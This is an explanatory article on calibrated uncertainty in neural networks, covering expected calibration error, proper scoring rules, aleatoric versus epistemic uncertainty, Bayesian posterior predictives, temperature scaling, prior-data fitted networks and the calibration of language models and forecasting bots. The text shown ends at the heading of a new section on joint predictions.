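# Calibrated uncertainty in neural networks: point estimates, Bayesian sampling and the ensemble Kalman filter

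## Predicted probabilities, calibration and the two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which are set from examples during training. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph or a sentence and return a probability for each possible label. Researchers who study uncertainty in neural networks examine how far users can rely on those probabilities and how to make them more reliable. This matters wherever someone acts on the probability as well as the label. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over whenever the network's confidence is low. This protects patients only if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low.

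Researchers disagree about how to get calibrated uncertainty from a neural network. Some hold that one well-trained network is enough, perhaps with a small correction afterwards. Bayesian researchers want a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting, and have borrowed tools for this from other sciences. One is the ensemble Kalman filter, which weather forecasters use to correct their simulations with new measurements. Others train a few ordinary networks and average their predictions.

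### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any real number. With two possible labels one logit $z$ is enough, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. With $K$ labels the network computes $K$ logits, and the softmax function turns them into $K$ positive numbers that add up to 1:

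$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these is the network's confidence. Doubling all three logits keeps the labels in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.87, so confidence depends on the overall scale of the logits. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, adjusts the confidence by dividing every logit by the same number. Softmax outputs always have the form of probabilities, but labels given a probability of 0.67 may not be correct 67% of the time.

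Whatever truth the numbers have must come from training. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights under which the labels in the training data are as probable as possible. In practice a computer minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label and $w$ the full list of weights. Training starts from random weights and lowers $L$ by changing them in many small steps. It produces one list of numbers, $\hat{w}$. Statisticians call a single best-fitting value like this a point estimate. A network that uses it is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

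### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 80% should come true. The idea is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so the forecaster had set those probabilities slightly too low. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because one dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not show that the probability was wrong.

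For a classifier with predicted label $\hat{Y}$, true label $Y$ and confidence $\hat{P}$, perfect calibration means

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and researchers sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the $M$ bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

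$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the 0.9 bin and 0 in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The ECE can be too low because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, a bin might contain 50 predictions at 0.65, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at 0.75, of which 30 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE although every probability in it is off by 0.15. Chance tends to raise the ECE. A perfectly calibrated network that makes 100 predictions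 at 0.8 will seldom get exactly 80 right; the typical miss is about 3, which appears in the ECE as a gap of 0.03. *V-ECE* (2026) gives this as the reason the usual estimate is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. Small differences in ECE between two methods may therefore be unreliable on test sets of a few thousand examples.

This version of ECE also checks only the top label. A network that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 passes if the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%, even though it swaps the probabilities of the other two labels. Silva Filho and colleagues call this weaker property confidence calibration, and complain that later authors do not always notice how much weaker it is.

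### Why calibration is not enough, and what to score instead

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) calls a classifier of this sort "perfectly-calibrated but useless". *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always stating the base rate can even give a lower measured ECE than reporting the true probability of each case, and that the other calibration measures then in use had the same defect.

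The remedy is to score each forecast against what happened. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. (Some authors report the same quantity with the sign reversed, as the log predictive density, where higher is better.) The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

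$$\text{log loss} = -\log p(\text{outcome}), \qquad \text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

With more than two labels, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all labels. Some authors divide this sum by two or by the number of labels, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

For example, over 400 days in the same town, the clouds are dark on 100 days, and it rains on 90 of those. It rains on 30 of the other 300 days. Three forecasters get the following average scores. Lower is better for every score, and the ECE compares the stated chance of rain with how often it rained.

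| Stated chance of rain | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| 90% on dark days, 10% otherwise | 0 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| 99.9% on dark days, 0.1% otherwise | 0.099 | 0.692 | 0.100 |

The ECE does not distinguish the lazy forecaster from the one who looks at the sky, but log loss and the Brier score do. The forecaster who exaggerates scores worse than the accurate one on every measure. Log loss ranks the exaggerator below even the lazy forecaster, while the Brier score ranks the exaggerator far above, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite log loss. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that such disagreements over imperfect forecasts are unavoidable, even with unlimited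 data, and that the choice of score should fit the use.

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. A rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well. If the true chance of rain is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected log loss is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, and setting its derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p = q$. The same calculation works for the Brier score. The absolute difference between $p$ and the outcome $y$ is not proper, though it looks just as sensible. When $q$ is 0.9, the expected difference keeps shrinking as $p$ rises to 1, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 1 instead of 0.9.

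Every proper score also splits into a calibration loss, which penalizes probabilities that do not match the frequencies, and a refinement loss, which penalizes giving the same probability to cases with different outcomes. In the table, the exaggerator's Brier score of 0.0998 is 0.0098 of calibration loss plus 0.09 of refinement loss, whereas the lazy forecaster's 0.21 is all refinement loss. A correction applied after training can remove calibration loss, but refinement loss falls only if the forecaster learns to tell the cases apart.

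Maximum likelihood minimizes log loss on the training data, so the ordinary way to train a classifier already uses a proper scoring rule. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) make this point in favor of standard training in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. However, a proper scoring rule guarantees only that the true probabilities give the best score in expectation, and a network trains on a finite set of examples that it may be able to memorize. Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence on them, and this confidence carries over to new inputs where the network makes mistakes. In one of their runs, on a set of small images with 100 labels, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on the test images got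 worse.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing whether a fair coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. A dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, but a record of a million earlier tosses would still leave the probability of heads at one half.

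The coin illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. The word illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. For a classifier, uncertainty is aleatoric when careful human readers disagree on a sentence's label, and epistemic when the sentence is about a subject that rarely appears in the training data.

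Some authors find the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty unclear. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew a coin's exact position and speed could predict the toss better than chance, so the classification of even this standard example depends on what information counts as available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede the same about data. Two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a researcher adds another, which shows that the apparent noise came from missing information. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split "a modeling convention" in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning*, Van Leeuwen, Chiu and Yang (2024), who study the atmosphere and can never rerun the same weather, decline to separate the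 two.

The definitions also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed a coin down to two candidates, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if measured by how much the remaining candidates disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the link between epistemic uncertainty and data by constructing a case in which no amount of data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind eliminates it. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers want to name. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarizes the defense that the split between aleatoric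 and epistemic uncertainty is sound as long as one states what may change, such as the amount of data, the set of measurements or the type of model. Under that condition the coin and the dictionary remain different, and the objections apply mainly to attempts to calculate exact amounts of the two uncertainties from a network.

### A distribution over weights

Bayesian methods treat the weights themselves as something to be uncertain about. They begin with a prior, $p(w)$, a probability distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$, the probability of the training data $D$ under the weights $w$:

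$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The result is the posterior. The denominator $p(D)$ does not depend on $w$ and only makes the total equal 1. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, a Bayesian lets every possible setting of the weights make its own prediction and averages them all, each in proportion to its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

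In a toy case, a network has only two possible settings, A and B, which are equally plausible before training. If the training data have probability 0.03 under A and 0.01 under B, the posterior probabilities are 75% for A and 25% for B. For a new input, a particular label has probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, so its posterior predictive probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Using only the better-fitting setting, A, would give 0.9.

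For a real network the integral runs over thousands or billions of weights and nobody can solve it exactly. The practical substitute is to draw $S$ sets of weights $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior, with one of the algorithms known as samplers, and take a plain average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

Three draws of A and one of B would again give 0.75. A deep ensemble uses the same averaging formula, but it gets its sets of weights by training several networks separately from different random starts, with no prior and no sampler.

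### The question in dispute

A network with a single set of weights outputs probabilities. Its training minimizes a proper scoring rule, and recalibration afterwards can remove much of the remaining calibration loss. If the network has learned the true probability of every label for every input, averaging over weights cannot improve its forecasts.

The argument for using more than one fixed network starts with inputs for which the data leave the answer open. A fixed network that outputs 0.5 gives the same number for an ambiguous sentence and for one on which other weights, equally compatible with the training data, would have given 0.9 or 0.1. Averaging predictions over different weights does not by itself separate the two cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that the posterior predictive for the next toss is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin about which nothing is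 known. The difference appears only in the spread of the individual predictions before averaging. They add that this spread may not matter to someone who must decide at once, but it does matter to someone who can wait, ask an expert or collect more data. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, think that even the spread is insufficient, because it reflects disagreement among the models at hand and leaves out whether the input resembles the training data.

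Two claims need separate tests. The first is that averaging predictions over many sets of weights gives better probabilities, which should improve log loss, Brier score and calibration on new data. The second is that the spread among their predictions carries useful information missing from the probabilities that a single fixed network outputs.

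## The case that one trained network is enough

### What log loss rewards

The defense of the single network begins with the loss that it minimizes in training. Suppose that label $k$ has true probability $p(k \mid x)$ for an input $x$, and that the network outputs $q(k \mid x)$. The expected log loss on a new example is then a sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(Y \mid X)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_X\Bigl[-\sum_k p(k \mid X)\log p(k \mid X)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_X\Bigl[\sum_k p(k \mid X)\log\frac{p(k \mid X)}{q(k \mid X)}\Bigr]$$

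The term on the left is the entropy of the labels, which comes from aleatoric uncertainty and which no network can change. The term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities lie from the true ones. It is never negative. For any positive number $u$, $\log u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$, and therefore

$$\sum_k p_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k} \;\le\; \sum_k p_k\Bigl(\frac{q_k}{p_k} - 1\Bigr) = \sum_k q_k - \sum_k p_k = 0.$$

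Inverting the fraction flips the sign and gives the KL divergence, so the expected loss is lowest when the network outputs the true probability of every label for every input that can occur.

If 70 of 100 careful readers would label a sentence as positive, a network that outputs 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.611 on it, all of which is entropy. A network that outputs 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.765, and the extra 0.154 is KL divergence.

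This derivation does not depend on how many sets of weights produce $q$. The average of a thousand networks' predictions is also a function from inputs to probabilities, and one large enough network could in principle learn it.

The conclusion rests on several assumptions. The network needs enough data that it cannot memorize its examples. If the ambiguous sentence appears once in the training set, with the label "positive", the loss on that sentence is lowest at an output of 1, and only similar sentences with the opposite label can pull the output back towards 0.7. The network must also be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. If the chance of an illness is high for the very young and the very old, a model whose logit can only rise or fall with age will be wrong however much data it gets. Training must also find good weights, and taking small steps downhill on a complicated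 loss surface does not guarantee that it will. Finally, the expectation covers only inputs from the same source as the training data, so the derivation does not constrain the outputs for other inputs.

### Overconfidence and a one-number repair

In practice the assumptions fail often enough to matter. The best-known evidence is from 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that calibration had become worse as classification error fell. The number of weights, the normalization of signals between layers and the strength of regularization (penalties that discourage extreme weights) all had strong effects on calibration. They left it to future work to explain why these changes improve accuracy but worsen calibration.

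They also found that a very simple repair, temperature scaling, often worked best. It has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual and then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out examples, which it has not seen in training, and record the logits.
3. Find the one positive number $T$, the temperature, that minimizes the log loss on those examples after dividing every logit by $T$.
4. Divide all later logits by the same $T$ before applying softmax.

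The third step, which *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) sets out for a network $f$ and $n$ held-out examples, amounts to

$$\min_{T > 0}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\bigl[\text{Softmax}(f(x_i)/T)\bigr]_{y_i}$$

As a function of $1/T$ this loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

Suppose a network with two labels produces a logit of 4 on each of 100 held-out examples and is right on 88 of them. The sigmoid function turns this logit into a probability of 0.982. Dividing the logit by a temperature of 2 lowers the probability to 0.881, and the average log loss falls from 0.498 to 0.367. The best temperature is about 2.01, which makes the probability match the accuracy of 0.88. For a logit of 1, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability from 0.731 to 0.622. Scaling doesn't change the sign of any logit, so the predicted labels and the accuracy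 stay the same.

A single temperature can only correct an error that runs in the same direction across all the predictions. If the network in the example was right on 98% of short sentences and 78% of long ones, with equally many of each, a temperature of 2 would give both groups 0.881. The bin would look well calibrated, but the probability would be about 0.1 too low for the short sentences and 0.1 too high for the long ones. Matrix and vector scaling instead multiply the logits by a table or list of fitted numbers, and *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant with a separate temperature for each class, fitted by minimizing ECE on the held-out data instead of log loss. Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that a single temperature often did better than more general methods, probably because a correction with many parameters can overfit the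 held-out set.

Later work on data from the same source has weakened the 2017 finding, but calibration still needs to be checked. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions, the sliding filters used in earlier designs. High accuracy therefore need not come with bad probabilities. Temperature scaling is still the standard first repair and the method researchers compare new ones against. It needs held-out data that resemble the data in use.

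### A fixed network with Bayesian predictions

Defenders of single networks can argue for more than calibration. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) are a direct counterexample to the common Bayesian view that a deterministic network cannot provide an average over many sets of weights. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced them. A PFN takes a whole small training set and one new case as input, and outputs probabilities for the new case's label without changing its weights.

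The training data are artificial. The designer first chooses a prior over tasks, for example over all the functions that might connect a patient's measurements to a diagnosis. The computer then repeats the same cycle a great many times: it draws a task from the prior, draws a dataset $D$ from the task, hides the label $y$ of one example $x$, and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss of the network's prediction for the hidden label. Averaged over all the datasets that the prior can produce, the loss is

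$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{D,x,y}\bigl[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Bigl[-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\log q(y \mid x, D)\Bigr].$$

This is the expected log loss from the start of the section, with the pair $(x, D)$ in place of $x$. By the same argument it is lowest when $q(y \mid x, D) = p(y \mid x, D)$. Because each dataset came from a task $t$ that the computer drew from the prior, the probability on the right is

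$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\,p(t \mid D)\,dt,$$

which is the posterior predictive. The network never sees the posterior over tasks, and nobody has to compute it.

For example, suppose that half the players in a league make 80% of their free throws and the other half make 20%. A new player makes the first shot. By Bayes' rule, the player is now 80% likely to be a good shooter, and the probability of making the second shot is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Simulating 1,000 players gives the same number. About 400 good shooters and 100 bad ones make the first shot, and about 320 and 20 of these also make the second, which is 340 out of 500, or 68%. A network trained on such simulations must output 0.68 after one successful shot to minimize log loss, because that is how often the second shot goes in.

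Müller and colleagues first tested the idea on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions for which a formula gives the exact posterior predictive. Their PFN was a transformer, a type of network in which each input item can draw on every other through weighted sums, known as attention. To predict a number, it outputs a probability for each of many narrow intervals. Its means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match extended to datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved with the number of simulated datasets used in training.

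The next test left some properties of the Gaussian process uncertain, such as how smooth the functions are. The exact posterior predictive can't be computed in this case, but log loss on simulated data still ranks the methods correctly, because it equals the KL divergence from the true posterior predictive plus a constant. The PFN came closer to the true posterior predictive than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times faster than the first, which picks the single best-fitting value for each uncertain property, and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than the second, a widely used sampler called NUTS.

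They then used Bayesian neural networks as the prior, so that each simulated task was itself a small network with random weights. The PFN approximated the average over those weights orders of magnitude faster than NUTS did. This result bears most directly on the dispute, because a network with one set of weights reproduced predictions that by definition come from many sets. However, the networks in the prior were tiny. Both had two layers, one with 3 inputs and a hidden width of 5, the other with 8 inputs and a hidden width of 64. The result therefore doesn't demonstrate that a PFN can do the same for the posterior over a large image classifier.

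Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, explain how a transformer can do this calculation. For a Gaussian process with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior predictive at a new input $x$ is a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu = k_x^\top (G + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} Y, \qquad \tau = \kappa(x,x) + \sigma^2 - k_x^\top (G + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_x.$$

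Here $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two inputs, $G$ holds the similarities among the observed inputs, $k_x$ their similarities to the new one, and $Y$ the observed values. Both formulas require solving a system of linear equations with the same matrix. A classical method starts from zero and repeatedly corrects the answer by a similarity-weighted sum of the remaining errors. A layer of attention also computes similarity-weighted sums, so one layer can carry out one correction. Kang and colleagues give weights that make attention layers do this, prove that the error in the mean and variance shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and show that a few simple layers at the end can turn the mean and variance into probabilities for intervals. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Their simulations support the idea that it does, because the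 error of transformers trained in the usual PFN way fell as they added layers and narrowed the intervals.

A real network normally cannot match the posterior predictive exactly, as Nagler (2023) points out in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Even perfect training would therefore give only the closest approximation the network can represent, and real training stops short of the optimum. Nagler also sees no reason to expect Bayesian behavior on dataset sizes that were absent from training. TabPFN, a well-known PFN for tabular data, was trained on simulated tables of at most 1,023 rows, yet its predictions keep improving on larger tables. Nagler attributes this to a non-Bayesian effect in which each row has less influence as the table grows. This reduces the random error, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that the systematic error also disappears. Kang and colleagues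 found that transformers failed on datasets larger than those used in training unless their attention weights were normalized to add up to 1. Normalized transformers remained stable, but their errors still grew with the size of the dataset.

A different weakness appeared when Kang and colleagues applied a PFN to house prices in Sacramento. Its predictions closely followed those of a Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby sales, where a buyer would most need a reliable estimate of uncertainty.

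The prior must also fit the task. In the free-throw example, a player who makes 60% of shots belongs to neither group. The longer the player's record, the more confidently a PFN trained on that league will treat the player as an 80% shooter, because 80% is the closer of the two rates in its prior. Nagler proves more generally that the posterior predictive converges to the member of the prior closest to the truth in KL divergence. Simeone and Romano (2025) note in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* that any posterior is valid only as far as its prior and likelihood agree with the real source of the data. A sampler given the same prior would therefore make the same mistake, and it would take longer to run.

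PFNs therefore refute the claim that a deterministic network cannot make Bayesian predictions, but they do not show that an ordinary classifier makes them. An ordinary classifier learns from one dataset, whereas a PFN learns from a vast number of simulated ones, so it can learn how often each kind of evidence misleads. The Bayesian averaging still takes place, but only once, during training. PFNs do not settle whether a single output probability can also show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic, which is the subject of another objection.

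### What language models know about their own accuracy

A large language model is also a single network with fixed weights. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the first stage of its training, called pre-training, minimizes log loss over a huge amount of text. The scoring-rule argument should apply here if it applies anywhere, and early measurements agreed with it. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large pre-trained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was also well calibrated on a set of exam questions after pre-training, but less so after the later training that made it an assistant.

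Proper scoring rules help explain the drop. Later training often rewards the model for answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.7, answer B is right with probability 0.3, and a right answer earns one point. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and B otherwise, its expected reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. Expected log loss, by contrast, is lowest at $q = 0.7$. *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) similarly attributes part of language models' overconfidence to training and evaluation practices that reward a model for always giving an answer.

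Users seldom see token probabilities, so they mostly have to rely on what the model writes about its own confidence. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested how well calibrated this stated confidence is in eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which now have newer versions. They asked 400 questions about population statistics, such as how many Germans are extremely conscientious or how common diabetes is in a given country, and asked for a best estimate with a 95% interval. A calibrated model's intervals would contain the true value about 95% of the time, but these did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did before answering.

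Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 9.5%. More reasoning did not help consistently. It made the intervals somewhat wider but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value. Predictions on health questions were particularly biased towards low numbers, with a median of 18.0% when the median true value was 40.3%. The models did have some relevant knowledge, since their estimates on personality questions beat a flat guess of 50% about 89% of the time.

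This result matters to Bayesians because some researchers hope to use language models as a source of priors. Hobor and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, OpenEstimate, in which Marzoev and colleagues asked six leading models for priors over unknown quantities. The priors were often inaccurate and overconfident, and there too the amount of reasoning made little difference.

Hobor and colleagues also repaired the intervals with one number, using conformal prediction, a method that widens intervals until they contain the truth often enough on past cases. They set aside 30% of the answers and divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval. They then chose a value $\hat{q}$ that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed, and replaced each new interval with the estimate plus or minus $\hat{q}$ times the original width. If $\hat{q}$ is 2, an estimate of 25 with an interval from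 20 to 30 gets a new interval from 5 to 45. For most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset, the new intervals contained the truth close to 95% of the time. The coverage guarantee holds on average over questions of the same kind, and the intervals are wide.

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence correctly. Yax and colleagues trained ten models with openly available weights to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether their answer would be right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed the model's real accuracy. On other subjects they followed its consistency, meaning how strongly it concentrated its probability on one answer. Consistency and accuracy often go together, but a model that has firmly learned the wrong capital city for a country will name it every time, and if its predictions follow consistency,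 it will report high confidence. Yax and colleagues found that models learned to track consistency early in training and carried this over to new datasets, while they learned to track accuracy later and only near the training data. Calibration training may therefore leave confident errors undetected outside its own subject area, which seriously weakens the case for relying on a single network.

Training on Bayesian answers looks more promising. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend one of three flights to a user with unknown preferences over price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model sees which flight the user preferred. A separate program, the Bayesian assistant, updates a probability distribution over the possible preferences by Bayes'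 rule and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. One language model learned from the assistant's recommendations, and another from the user's choices.

The model trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed with the assistant on 84% of test cases. The model trained on true choices agreed on 69%, and the original model was near the chance level of one third. True choices contain everything the assistant works from, but they can also depend on preferences that the earlier rounds have not revealed, whereas the assistant's recommendations follow from what those rounds show. When the model trained on recommendations disagreed with the assistant, it still gave an average of 52% of its probability to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the last. The language models put more probability on their preferred flight than the assistant did, so they remained somewhat overconfident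 even when they made Bayesian choices.

### Forecasting with repeated answers

Forecasting real events is a harder test, because no model can have memorized the outcomes. Metaculus, a platform where people and programs assign probabilities to future events, runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI systems ("bots"). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A team with badly exaggerated probabilities would probably have done much worse, but the scores do not isolate calibration, because they are relative to competitors' forecasts and also reflect the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

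*AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's summary of its own analyses, reports a more direct measurement. Applying Platt scaling to the bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on questions with several options. Platt scaling is similar to temperature scaling but fits two numbers, one to multiply the logit and one to shift it. The improvement implies that the original forecasts were miscalibrated. The gains are small, which suggests the errors were far milder than those in the interval study, though the tasks differ and the bots could search the news.

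Most of these systems combine several forecasts. Metaculus's own baseline bots combine five per question, and 86% of the prize winners in fall 2025 did the same with several. Metaculus reports that the winner of the spring 2026 tournament aggregated multiple runs, and that the best open-source bot took the median over several different models. It is unclear how much this helps. In spring 2026 the top bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them. But *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, Metaculus's survey of the people who built the bots for that tournament, found no significant link between aggregating forecasts and a bot's score (r = −0.19, p = 0.236, across 41 bots). Adding more bots does not always help. In summer 2026 the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored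 12.08 below.

Five answers from one model all come from the same weights. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random, which leads it through different reasoning each time. Averaging the answers removes some of that randomness but cannot correct an error they all share. The bots that combine different models are closer to an ensemble, so their results support averaging over networks at least as much as they support the claim that one network is enough.

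## The case that one set of weights cannot show its own ignorance

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to show what a single probability leaves out. One coin is fair. The other always lands on the same side, but which side is unknown, and heads and tails are equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins. The chance of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin but 0.5 for the other, because its second toss always repeats the first.

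A classifier that predicts one toss at a time can therefore be perfectly calibrated when it outputs 0.5 for each coin. But this output doesn't show that the gambler would learn everything about the one-sided coin from one toss and nothing about the fair one.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy gives this difference a number. For a list of probabilities $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

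measured in bits. A toss with probability 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Bayesian methods work with many candidate predictions $p$, one for each plausible set of weights, and with their average $\bar p$. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

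The fair coin has one candidate probability of heads, 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The one-sided coin has two candidates, 0 and 1. Each has an entropy of 0, but the two probabilities average 0.5, the same as for the fair coin.

| | Fair coin | One-sided coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on one toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of two heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 1 bit | 0 bits |
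| Mutual information | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Total entropy measures how unpredictable the next toss is. Expected entropy is the part that would remain if the gambler learned which candidate is true, so it measures aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much the next toss reveals, on average, about which candidate is true, so it measures epistemic uncertainty. Most cases lie between the two coins and have some of each. In the earlier example of a network with two possible settings, A and B, the total entropy is 0.81 bits, of which 0.57 is expected entropy and 0.24 is mutual information.

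A fixed network has only one candidate prediction for each input. The average equals that prediction, so the mutual information is always 0, and the formula attributes all the network's uncertainty to noise in the data.

The formula is one choice among several. Replacing entropy with variance gives the one-sided coin an epistemic uncertainty of 0.5 and the fair coin 0. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* that nobody can observe the true epistemic uncertainty of a real network, so researchers judge a measure by how well it helps with tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. In their comparison over 14 benchmarks, no representation of epistemic uncertainty was best under every measure.

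### Why a sequence of decisions needs joint predictions

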